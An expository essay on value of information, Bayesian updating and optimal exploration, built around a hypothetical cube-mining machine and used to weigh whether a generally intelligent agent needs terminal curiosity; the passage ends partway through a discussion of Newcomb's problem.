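# Value of information and Bayes-optimal exploration as instrumental curiosity

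## Goals, beliefs and two kinds of curiosity

Instrumental curiosity is the seeking of information because it helps to reach some other goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make titanium cubes works a mine with a steady supply of ore, and it comes across a patch of ground with an odd color. The machine stops digging to survey the patch. The survey produces no cubes and takes time the machine could have spent making them. But there may be better ore under the patch than in the mine, and the machine can't find out without looking.

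If that is the only reason for the survey, the survey is a means, and a machine that already had a reliable map of the ore would skip it. The survey would also be an end if the machine cared about knowing what lies under odd patches even when that knowledge never led to a cube. Terminal curiosity is seeking information as an end in itself. An onlooker who sees only the survey can't tell which kind of machine is doing it.

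The case combines two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. The tools for analyzing the case are older and come from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

### What the machine wants and what it believes

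Suppose the mine yields 10 cubes a day. The patch is either rich and would yield 30 cubes a day, or barren and would yield none. Based on the patches it has encountered before, the machine estimates a probability of 0.2 that this one is rich.

To compare the two sites it needs a measure of how good each outcome is, which decision theorists call a utility. For this machine, utility is simply the number of cubes. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

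EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

Digging the patch has an expected utility of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6, and digging the mine has 10. Under expected utility theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility, so for a single day's work the machine should stay at the mine.

The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If a rich patch yielded 60 cubes, the outcomes would rank as before (rich patch, then mine, then barren patch), but digging the patch would now have an expected utility of 12 and be the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has the higher expected utility under one set of utilities (5 against 4), but leaving it at home does under another set that ranks the outcomes identically (4.4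 against 4). Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means rationally, but it has critics. Their reasons include risk aversion and imprecise probabilities, according to the companion entry *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022).

The 0.2 is the machine's prior, the probability it holds before it takes in new evidence. The machine then scans the patch with a scanner that gives a positive reading on 80% of rich patches and, by mistake, on 20% of barren ones. The reading is positive. How confident should the machine now be that the patch is rich?

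The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a procedure for updating beliefs without a formula. One lists every possibility with its probability, assigns zero to those the evidence rules out, and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

| Possibility | Before the scan | After a positive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, reading positive | 0.16 | 0.50 |
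| Rich, reading negative | 0.04 | 0 |
| Barren, reading positive | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Barren, reading negative | 0.64 | 0 |

The new probability, 0.5, is the posterior. Bayes' rule packs the same steps into one line:

P(rich given positive) = P(positive given rich) × P(rich) / P(positive) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.5

The scanner is right four times in five, but after a positive reading the probability that the patch is rich is only 0.5, because barren patches are so much more common that false positives are as frequent as true ones. That is still enough to change the machine's decision, since digging the patch now has an expected utility of 15, against 10 for the mine. A negative reading would have lowered the probability of a rich patch to about 0.06, and the machine would still have chosen the mine. The scan can be worth something to the machine because one of the two readings would change what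 it does.

Bayes' rule specifies how an agent should get from prior to posterior, but not where the prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, which roughly means that an agent should spread its confidence evenly unless it has a reason to do otherwise. The dispute matters for exploration because a machine whose prior gives rich patches a probability of exactly zero will keep that probability at zero whatever the scanner reads, so it will never have a reason to scan.

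### Acting over many days

So far the machine has made one choice. Most interesting agents make many choices in sequence, so an action that yields fewer cubes now can still be worth taking for what the agent learns from it.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number an agent receives after each action, which here is the number of cubes made that day. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines a policy as a rule for choosing actions from past actions and observations. Two examples are "always dig the mine" and "dig the patch for one day, stay there if it is rich, and otherwise go back to the mine for good".

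To compare policies, the agent has to add up rewards that arrive at different times. It usually does this by discounting, so that a reward one step later counts for a fixed fraction γ of the same reward now, a reward two steps later for γ², and so on. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) gives the quantity that a reinforcement learner maximizes as the expected sum of γᵗ × rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time t. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

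Without the scanner, the machine can learn about the patch only by digging there for a day. With γ = 0.9, staying at the mine for ten cubes a day forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Trying the patch yields 6 cubes on average on the first day. From then on the machine knows which site is better and works there, which yields 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 cubes a day on average. The discounted total is 6 + 126 = 132, so trying the patch is better even though it yields 4 fewer cubes on average on the first day. The two policies are equally good at γ = 0.5, and below that staying at the mine is better.

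Nothing in this calculation gives the machine any credit for knowing things. It counts cubes, and the trial day pays for itself in cubes.

This is a small bandit problem. McGill University's lecture slides *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026) introduce bandits as the simplest reinforcement learning problem. The name comes from slot machines. An agent faces several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and it can learn about an arm only by pulling it. The same arms remain available whichever one it pulls.

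Often that last condition fails. If the patch is a day's drive from the mine, the machine's location today limits what it can dig tomorrow. The standard model is then a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state (here, the machine's location) and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A bandit is an MDP with only one state. The machine makes no cubes on the drive out and, if the patch is barren, none on the drive back. With the same ore and odds, this raises the break-even γ from 0.5 to about 0.85, so only a fairly patient machine should explore the patch.

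Choosing between the site that looks best so far and a site that might turn out better is a choice between exploiting and exploring. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that an agent that always exploits keeps repeating one action and may never discover that an action with a lower current estimate is better, while an agent that always explores at random never uses what it has learned. For an agent with a prior and a discount factor, there is in principle an optimal amount of exploration, and the cube machine's single trial day is an example.

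### Knowing as a means and as an end

Expected utility theory also makes the difference between the two kinds of curiosity exact. The Stanford entry on expected utility describes outcomes as the objects of an agent's non-instrumental preferences and acts as the objects of its instrumental ones. For the cube machine, surveying is only an act. Its outcomes are numbers of cubes, so two outcomes with equally many cubes are equally good, whatever the machine has learned. To make the machine terminally curious, a designer would include knowledge in the outcomes, for instance by adding 2 points of utility, the same as for two cubes, each time the machine finds out what is under a patch.

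The two machines behave differently when neither could ever dig a patch, such as one under a city. If surveying it would reveal nothing about any other patch, the plain cube machine won't survey it, because the result can't help it get more cubes. The machine with the extra 2 points will, provided surveying reduces its cube total by less than two. One agent can have both motives, and the extra points would also make it survey diggable patches somewhat more often than cubes alone would justify.

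People will sometimes wait a few seconds for information that is useless in the task at hand. In one experiment in *Curiosity or savouring?* (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a vase of red and blue marbles, each color standing for a sum of money to win or lose. A computer drew a marble at random, and participants won or lost that sum whether or not they saw the draw. To see it, they had to wait an extra three to six seconds. The 34 participants chose to wait on 45.4% of trials, and across the study curiosity rose with uncertainty about the result, for losses as well as gains. The experimenters left out two people who wrongly believed they could influence the draw, since the information might have seemed useful to them. The experiment doesn't settle whether people value knowing for its own sake or carry over a habit that is usually useful elsewhere.

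The word "curiosity" covers more than these two motives. Soares's 2023 post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes between doing the things that curiosity makes humans do, being curious in the way humans are, and caring about curiosity as an end. An agent might notice its own surprises and investigate them without any feeling that resembles human wonder. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which is about agents built on large language models, would reserve it for systems that choose actions partly by how much they expect to improve their own predictions, as opposed to systems driven by task reward alone. The plain cube machine would probably not count as curious in this sense, however many patches it surveyed.

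### What "needs" can mean

Does a generally intelligent agent need a built-in drive to learn, or does the pursuit of ordinary goals supply all the exploring it requires?

Jiang and colleagues hold that a system becomes increasingly general if and only if open-ended exploration supplies its data, meaning exploration that keeps finding new challenges beyond any fixed dataset or simulator. They argue that an agent that keeps its old solutions and goes on meeting new problems will build up broad abilities, and that there is no reason to expect an agent that explores less to build up more. This gives weaker support for a drive inside the agent than it may first appear, because on their account the designer can do some of the exploring by choosing what the system trains on next. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) makes an older case for such a drive. It proposes an internal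 reward for discovering regularities in the incoming data, which keeps an agent investigating even when outside reward is rare or absent.

On the other side, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesize in *Reward is enough* that maximizing reward is sufficient to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including knowledge and learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) illustrates how this could work for exploration with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which maximizes expected reward under a prior that covers every computable environment. AIXI receives no bonus for novelty. It begins very uncertain, explores when it expects exploring to be useful, and stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to explore in broadly this way, by estimating what information is worth.

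Part of the disagreement comes from the word "needs", which has at least three readings here.

On the logical reading, the claim means that no agent could be generally intelligent without terminal curiosity, so a single possible counterexample would refute it. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky offers as a counterexample an agent that wants only paperclips. He argues that it could do science well without a separate desire to do science, as long as it understood as well as people do why certain investigations yield knowledge that will be useful later.

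A different claim is that an agent with limited computing power needs a built-in curiosity drive. The cube machine's calculation was easy because there were only two sites and two possibilities. No physical machine could do the full calculation in a rich environment, and a crude built-in taste for novelty might earn more reward than a crude attempt at the calculation. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, reports one account of intrinsic motivation as a way to help bounded agents when maximizing the real objective directly would be too difficult. The designer adds the curiosity reward as a means to better performance on the task, but the agent then pursues novelty as one of its ends. A commenter on Soares's post grants that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behavior, but asks how a system could develop that far without a drive.

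The last reading concerns what training tends to produce, whether or not the result is strictly necessary. According to Gwern Branwen's *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, curiosity emerges only when the environment holds novelty that an agent can learn to exploit, the agent lives long enough for learning to be worth the effort, and it can remember what it found. Thousands of copies of a program that pool their experience might each need very little curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would need human-style curiosity, but they allow that language models may come, through training, to value for their own sake some strategies that began as useful habits.

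An argument can succeed on one of these readings and fail on another. For example, no computer could run AIXI, so its behavior is evidence about what is logically possible, but it provides little evidence about what designers should build into a robot with a small processor or what a given training process will produce.

An observer can judge a particular learner's exploration in five stages. The first is to work out the value of a single piece of information, such as one scan of one patch. By a classic theorem, free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff under standard assumptions. The second is to consider planning over many steps, since exploring early can bring benefits for a long time afterwards. The third is to check the prior, because an agent that plans perfectly can still stop exploring too soon if it starts from the wrong beliefs. The fourth is to allow for the agent's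 limits, including the time and computation it needs to think. The last is to test whether the agent explores more than its other goals would justify, since only the excess would be a sign of terminal curiosity.

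## Working out what a piece of information is worth

The cube machine's scan of the odd patch had some value because one of the two readings would have changed where it dug. Decision theorists can calculate that value using only expected utilities.

Suppose the machine must commit to one of two sites for a season. Site A is certain to yield 50 cubes. Site B has a 0.4 probability of being rich and yielding 100 cubes; otherwise it is barren and yields none. Before committing, the machine can buy a test of site B. It can work out what the test is worth in five steps.

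1. List the acts (dig A, dig B), the possible states of the world (B is rich, B is barren) and the payoff of each act in each state.
2. Find the best act on present beliefs. Site B yields 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, so the best act is to dig A, for 50.
3. For each result the test could give, work out the posterior and find the best act.
4. Average the payoffs of those best acts, weighting each by the probability of the result that leads to it.
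5. Subtract the figure from step 2.

If the test is always right, the machine will dig B when B is rich and A when B is barren. Its average payoff is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 cubes, so the value of perfect information is 70 − 50 = 20 cubes.

Most tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether B is rich or barren. A positive reading then has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a negative one 0.56. Each entry below is the probability of a reading times the average payoff of an act after that reading.

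| | Positive reading | Negative reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig A | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Dig B | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Best act for each reading | 32 | 28 | 60 |

The test is worth 60 − 50 = 10 cubes. If it were right only 55% of the time, the positive column would be 24.5 for A and 22 for B, and the negative column would be 25.5 for A and 18 for B. The machine would dig A after either reading, so the test would be worth nothing.

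### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The table also contains the proof of the theorem that free information can't make an agent worse off on average. Write g(a, e) for the entry in the row of act a and the column of result e:

g(a, e) = sum over states s of P(s) × P(e given s) × U(a, s)

An agent that chooses without the test has to pick one row and take its total. An agent that tests first can pick the largest entry in each column and add those up. The theorem is the inequality between the two:

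sum over e of [max over a of g(a, e)] ≥ max over a of [sum over e of g(a, e)]

The inequality holds because the largest entry in a column is at least as large as the entry in the row the agent would have picked without the test. The left side is larger whenever some result the agent thinks possible would make another act better than its original choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states the condition in almost these terms. A result that leaves the original choice tied for best adds no value.

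The proof assumes that the test is free, that testing doesn't alter the sites, and that the machine will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best act. When an assumption like these fails, free information can do harm.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem is about averages. With probability 0.12, the 80% test will give a positive reading on a barren site, and the machine will lose the 50 cubes it would have had from A. With probability 0.32, the test will correctly send it to a rich site B, for a gain of 50. The average gain is therefore 0.32 × 50 − 0.12 × 50, the same 10 cubes as before. True evidence can also mislead. In Pettigrew's example, someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely gets 8 units of utility from staying indoors, or from going out gets 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. They stay in unless they learn that it is either sunny or windy, in which case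 they go out. If it is in fact windy, they get 6 instead of 8. The information was still worth having on average, because sun and wind were equally likely and the gain in sun is three times the loss in wind.

### Where the theorem came from

The theorem answers a question that puzzled philosophers of probability in the early twentieth century. John Maynard Keynes held that a probability is a relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view, the chance that a horse will win given only its jockey's name is as correct as the chance given everything known about the race. Why, then, should anyone prefer to base a bet on the second? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes how Keynes raised the problem in 1921 and found it "highly perplexing".

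In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson argued that knowing more can't lower a bettor's total expected gain over a long series of bets. She compared two people who face the same bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of colored coins. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%, and one bettor sees the color before each flip while the other knows only the average for the bag. The better-informed bettor can always make the bet that the other would make, and departs from it only when another bet has a higher expected gain.

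Frank Ramsey had already found a version of the result at Cambridge in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey plotted the expected payoff of an agent's best act against the probability the agent gives a claim, and showed that the curve bends upward. For the cube machine, the curve stays at 50 until the probability that B is rich reaches 0.5, then climbs to 100. A perfect test moves the machine to one end of the curve or the other, so its average payoff lies on the straight line joining the ends. At a probability of 0.4, the line is at 70 and the curve is at 50, and the gap of 20 is the value of the information. Ramsey also treated evidence that shifts the probability without settling the claim, as the imperfect test does.

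Leonard Savage proved the theorem again in 1954 within his general theory of rational choice. His informal reason, quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, was that a person who has made an observation "is free to ignore" it. I. J. Good's three-page note of 1967 became the standard reference. Good applied the theorem to evidence an agent already has by treating consulting one's own records as another free observation.

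Ronald Howard's contribution was to treat the value of information as a price. He imagined a company bidding for a contract that could ask a clairvoyant what its rivals would bid, and calculated what the answer would be worth. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits his 1966 paper with the first definition of the value of information, though Hosiasson and Ramsey had compared the same two quantities decades earlier. The cube machine should give up at most 20 cubes for a perfect test of site B and at most 10 for the 80% test. No test of B can be worth more than the perfect one, so 20 cubes is the upper limit for any of them. An agent can often use such a limit to reject an investigation that would use too many resources, without working out how accurate it would be.

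### Why a little information can be worth nothing

If the machine digs B after a positive reading and A after a negative one, it collects an average of 50q + 20 cubes, where q is the test's accuracy. It can also ignore the test and collect 50. The test is therefore worth 50q − 30 cubes when that is positive, and otherwise zero. This means the test is worth something only if its accuracy exceeds 60%, even though a test with 51% accuracy carries some information. Above 60%, each percentage point adds half a cube.

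A 55% test is worthless here because the machine prefers A as long as the probability of a rich B is below 0.5, and the test would only move that probability from 0.4 to about 0.45 or 0.35. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains more generally that with a finite list of acts, information that barely moves an agent's beliefs is worthless unless the agent starts exactly on the border between two choices.

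Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a broader result in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out a version with finitely many states and test results, in which a number θ measures how informative the test is and zero means not at all. If the probabilities of the results change smoothly as θ rises from zero, and the agent's best act after each result approaches a single act as θ falls to zero, then the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero. The theorem also covers choices along a continuous scale, such as what price to charge. There, a little information changes the act only slightly, and the gain from a slight correction to a nearly optimal price is smaller still.

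It follows that information, if it is ever useful, must bring increasing returns over some range. Three independent 55% tests illustrate this for the machine. One test alone is worth nothing, and so are two, because even two positive readings leave the probability of a rich B just under 0.5. Three positive readings raise it to about 0.55, and the three tests together are worth about 0.6 cubes. Chade and Schlee conclude that agents won't buy information in small quantities, and that a small change in its price can make them jump from buying none to buying a lot. An agent that passes up a cheap, weak test may therefore still have a use for the facts.

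There are two exceptions. If B were rich with probability 0.5, the machine would be indifferent between the sites, and any accuracy above 50% would be worth something. A weak test can also be worth something if it reveals the truth about B with a small probability and otherwise gives no result, because the machine's posterior then either stays at the prior or goes to certainty. With a 1% chance of revealing the truth, the test is worth 1% of 20 cubes, or 0.2 cubes.

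Whitmeyer builds on this to argue that information needn't show increasing returns. He measures the amount of information by how far a test is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and lets the agent have whichever test of a given size suits its decision best. Returns then never increase, and even the smallest amount is worth something. By one such measure, the expected fall in Shannon entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty), the 55% test carries about as much information as a one-in-140 chance of learning the truth about B, but the test is worth nothing to the machine and the chance is worth about 0.14 cubes. If someone instead picks the least useful test of each size, the value of information again starts out flat for almost every prior. Which result applies therefore depends on the tests an agent can actually get, and a machine that can get only a weak scanner is in the situation Radner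 and Stiglitz describe.

### Which goals give information a value

The five steps don't depend on the payoffs being cubes. For example, a second machine might aim to house as many families as possible, where ore-rich ground is too toxic to build on. Site A has room for 50 families. Site B has room for 90 if it is barren and none if it is rich.

The builder does better if B is barren, and on present beliefs it would choose B, for an average of 0.6 × 90 = 54 families. With a perfect test it would house an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, so perfect information is worth 20 to it as well. The 80% test is worth 11.2. Even the 55% test is worth 0.2, because 54 and 50 are close enough for a weak reading to change the choice. The two machines have the same beliefs and the same tests available, and differ only in the payoffs in step 1. One does better if B is barren and the other if it isn't,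 but both have a reason to investigate it.

A perfect test of B is worthless to an agent only if some single act is best in every state the agent thinks possible. This can happen because the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, or because it cares only about something the state doesn't affect, such as staying close to a depot next to site A. It can also happen when the agent cares a great deal about the state but can't act on the answer, as with a machine that can't add ore to the ground but whose only goal is for there to be as much there as possible.

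Information about the state has no value for a goal under which one act is best in every state. If the payoffs for n acts in each of m equally detailed states are drawn independently from the same continuous range, the chance of getting such a goal is 1 / n^(m−1). With two acts and two states the chance is one half, so the claim that nearly any goal makes information valuable is false for the smallest problems. With ten acts and five states it is one in 10,000, so in this sense the claim is true of agents with many options in a varied world. Real goals aren't random draws, though, and even when information has positive value, that value may be too small to justify getting it.

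### Comparing tests when the goal is unknown

An observer often knows what an agent could find out without knowing exactly what it wants. Even so, some tests are better than others whatever the agent's goal. The statistician David Blackwell worked out which ones in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Pettigrew describes the paper as the standard reference in economics.

Reversing each reading of the 80% test at random with probability 5/12 gives a test that is right 55% of the time, for rich and barren sites alike. An agent with the 80% test can reproduce the 55% test this way, so it can do at least as well at any task. By Blackwell's theorem, test X is worth at least as much as test Y to every agent, whatever its prior and payoffs, if and only if adding noise to X's results can reproduce Y. The noise must be independent of the facts, given X's result.

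Many pairs of tests fail this criterion in both directions. Suppose test X reads positive on half of all rich sites and never on a barren one, while test Y reads positive on every rich site and on half of the barren ones. A positive from X proves that a site is rich, and a negative from Y proves that it is barren. For the cube machine, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 5. If site A yielded 20 cubes instead of 50, the machine would prefer B before any test. X would then be worth nothing, because the machine would still choose B after a negative reading. Y would be worth 6, because a negative reading would make the machine switch from a barren B to A. No single scale of informativeness can rank X and Y correctly in both cases, so an agent's choice between such tests is some evidence about its payoffs.

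### Finding useful facts from a diagram

Sometimes an observer doesn't know the probabilities but does know what causes what. A causal influence diagram represents this knowledge as nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes represent facts about the world, one represents the agent's decision, and at least one represents the utility the agent is trying to raise. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent observes that fact before it chooses.

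Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to improve their fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count from a fitness tracker, which the system observes. A rough estimate of walking distance is calculated from the step count alone. The system would benefit from observing physical activity directly, but not from observing the distance estimate, which contains no information beyond the step count.

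The general test is whether an unblocked path in the diagram connects the fact to a utility that the decision can affect. If so, the fact is called d-connected to that utility. The path may follow arrows in either direction. Observing a node in the middle of a path usually blocks it, as observing the step count does here. The exception is a node where two arrows on the path meet head to head, which blocks the path unless the agent observes that node or something it causes.

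The head-to-head rule explains why an agent might investigate its own instruments. Suppose the cube machine's scanner works perfectly with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives random readings, which makes it right 80% of the time. Knowing whether the scanner is broken is worthless by itself, because it has no bearing on the ore. But the ore and the scanner's condition both affect the reading, so once the machine has the reading, the scanner's condition matters too. A machine that knows both the reading and the scanner's condition can expect 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 cubes, compared with 60 from the reading alone, so checking the scanner is worth 2 cubes.

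Everitt and colleagues prove that for a single decision the test can't be improved. Observing a fact that fails it is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs, while observing a fact that passes is valuable for at least some probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram. The diagram is most reliable for ruling facts out, because a fact can pass and still be worthless in a particular case. For example, the result of the 55% test of site B passes but is worth nothing to the cube machine.

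Designers can use value of information to predict which information would not help a system. In one published example, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and so the grade. If the model already observes the school, observing race would not improve its predictions. Its best predictions can still vary with race, however, because school and race are correlated.

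## Checking whether free information can do harm

The proof that free information never lowers expected utility depends on assumptions that not every agent meets. An agent that turns down a free test may have no use for the answer, but it may also have a good reason to avoid it. The theorem applies to an agent if all of the following are true:

1. Getting the information changes none of the agent's options or payoffs.
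2. Nobody else acts differently because the agent has it.
3. The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.
4. Its preferences will be the same when it chooses as they are now.
5. The possible results exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it got.
6. Its choices are not themselves evidence about the facts its payoffs depend on.
7. It has a single precise probability for each possibility.
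8. It ranks acts by expected utility.

### Hidden costs and other players

Someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk may not want to hear who the murderer is. Bradley and Steele (2016) reply in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that this information isn't free, because it makes the book less enjoyable. A scan that might cause site B to collapse isn't free either. Pettigrew notes that the agent can subtract such losses from the value of the information, even if they differ between states of the world.

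Information can also be harmful because of how others respond to it. Suppose the cube machine owns a patch that is equally likely to be rich or barren. A rich patch is worth 80 cubes to the machine and 100 to a neighbor with a better drill, while a barren one is worth nothing to either. The machine names a price, and the neighbor accepts if it expects the patch to be worth at least that much. If neither knows what is under the patch, the machine can sell it for 50, which is more than the 40 it would average by digging.

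Now the machine gets a free and perfect scan. Only the machine sees the result, but the neighbor knows about the scan. The machine would never sell a rich patch for less than 80, so the neighbor can infer that a patch on sale for less is barren. The neighbor would also refuse a price of 80 or more, because the machine would ask the same price for a barren patch, and a patch that might be either is worth only 50 to the neighbor. There is no sale, and the machine averages 40.

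| | Rich patch | Barren patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan, and the neighbor knows it | Sells for 50 | Sells for 50 | 50 |
| Scan, and the neighbor knows it | Digs, for 80 | No sale, 0 | 40 |
| Scan, and the neighbor suspects nothing | Digs, for 80 | Sells for 50 | 65 |
| Scan, and the neighbor sees the result | Sells for 100 | No sale, 0 | 50 |

The machine loses 10 cubes by scanning if the neighbor knows about the scan, but gains 15 if the neighbor doesn't suspect it. Because of that gain, a neighbor that knows the machine could scan in secret will expect it to have done so and will refuse to buy. The machine then averages 40 cubes even if it never scans. To get back to 50, it must either give up the scanner in a way the neighbor can see or show the neighbor the scan result.

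*The value of ignorance* reaches a similar conclusion about a standard model of contracts, in which an agent can gather private information before it signs. With two possible states, the agent gains strategically from the possibility of remaining ignorant, and the article finds no equilibrium in which it is perfectly informed, even if more information costs nothing. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.)

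The best reply is that the theorem compares knowing with not knowing while the rest of the world stays the same, so it still holds for a scan that nobody else knows about. If others will respond to the scan, the agent has to include their responses in the payoffs.

### Agents that distrust their later selves

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, describes Ann, who can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin. She wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong, so she does best not to bet. Before deciding, she can see the first flip for free. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and take heads on the first flip as a sign that tails is due. She would then make a bet that loses 50 cents on average. Seeing the flip is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should look away however small ε is, even if she would never in fact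 commit the fallacy.

The first flip couldn't have helped Ann in any case. When information is useful, it takes more doubt to make it harmful. The 80% test of site B was worth 10 cubes to the cube machine. If the machine read the result backwards, it would average 30 cubes instead of the 50 it could get without the test. If it has a probability ε of making this mistake, the test is worth 10(1 − ε) − 20ε, which is negative only if ε is above 1/3. In a similar example from Neth, where the coin's bias is unknown, Ann should avoid looking if she thinks she has more than a 1/7 chance of overreacting.

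Neth proves that for any agent with some doubt that it will update correctly, there is a decision where it should refuse some free information. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best. Neth suggests that this kind of doubt explains why teachers grade without seeing students' names and why people avoid accurate information from someone who wants to manipulate them, and he adds that AI agents can malfunction too.

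One reply is to limit the principle to agents who are certain that they will respond rationally, as Ye does in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. The theorem then holds, but few real agents should be that certain. In practice, it is more useful to compare the likely loss from errors with the gain from a correct response.

An agent can also go wrong by overlooking part of its evidence. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an agent learns something true that makes a bet look attractive, but overlooks that it is offered the bet only when the bet would lose. The theorem holds for an agent that doesn't know which decision it will face, as long as it updates on the offer when it comes.

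Free information can also do harm when an agent's preferences change. Suppose the cube machine must choose tomorrow between digging, which yields 9 cubes that day, and repairing its drill, which yields either 24 or 16 extra cubes the day after, with equal probability. Today it counts all cubes equally, so it prefers the repair either way. But it knows that tomorrow it will count that day's cubes double, so digging will seem worth 18. If it doesn't know what the repair will yield, it will expect 20 cubes and repair the drill, but if it learns that the yield is 16, it will dig. By its present preferences, the free information lowers its average from 20 cubes to 16.5.

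An agent that discounts by a constant factor γ doesn't have this problem, because the relative weight of any two days stays the same as time passes. The classic remedy for agents that do have it is to limit their later choices. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him jump overboard, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Bradley and Steele use this story to explain sophisticated choice, in which an agent treats its later self as another player whose moves it can predict but not control. If the cube machine could commit itself today to the repair, the information would do no harm.

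### Evidence that doesn't identify itself

The theorem allows for noisy tests. The 80% test is often wrong about site B, but the machine always registers correctly whether the reading was positive.

True evidence can harm an agent that ignores how it came to receive it. In Pettigrew's example, a man's handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. When asked about the color, he will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so its expected value before asking is −1/3. A listener who only rules out the color the man left out will give teal a probability of 1/2 after either answer and take the bet. The listener can predict this rise in confidence before asking, which is a sign that they are updating incorrectly.

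Here the listener can fix the problem by updating on the fact that the man gave a particular answer. The answer "teal or ochre" then proves that the handkerchief is ochre, so the listener bets only after "rose or teal", and asking is worth 1/3. Pettigrew cites Miriam Schoenfield's proof that updating this way maximizes expected utility even when the possible pieces of evidence overlap.

It may not always be possible to update in this way. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow discuss Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with no markings. In a simplified version, the hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. The agent can bet on odd or even, winning 4 if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong, so neither bet is worth taking before looking. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2. Even now seems twice as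 likely as odd, so the agent bets on even and loses 6. It would lose 6 in the same way at every other position, and it knows this before it looks.

On this account of perception, the agent can't work out the position from the fact that only a hand at 1 would leave exactly 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities, because it can't tell that these are the three its glance has left. For all it knows, its evidence is that the hand is at 1, 2 or 3.

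Many people would reply that an agent can always tell what its evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to refute this, but they argue that a principle as obvious as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception. Another objection is that a glance would make the middle of the remaining range more probable than the rest. They show that a harmful pair of bets still exists if each neighboring position gets a probability above 1/4, which means the true position gets less than half.

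### Choices that are evidence

Digging changes the mine, but this doesn't undermine the theorem, because the payoff table already lists what each act would yield for each possible amount of ore. A problem arises when an act is evidence of facts it doesn't affect. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the probabilities of its outcomes given that the agent performs it, whether or not the act causes them.

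In a version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put 100 cubes in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box, which holds one cube. An evidential agent that can't see inside takes only the closed box and expects 99 cubes. If it looked first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, since the second would add a cube either way. But its taking both is strong evidence that the closed box is empty, so it expects only 2 cubes if it looks, and would give up as many as 97 cubes to avoid looking.

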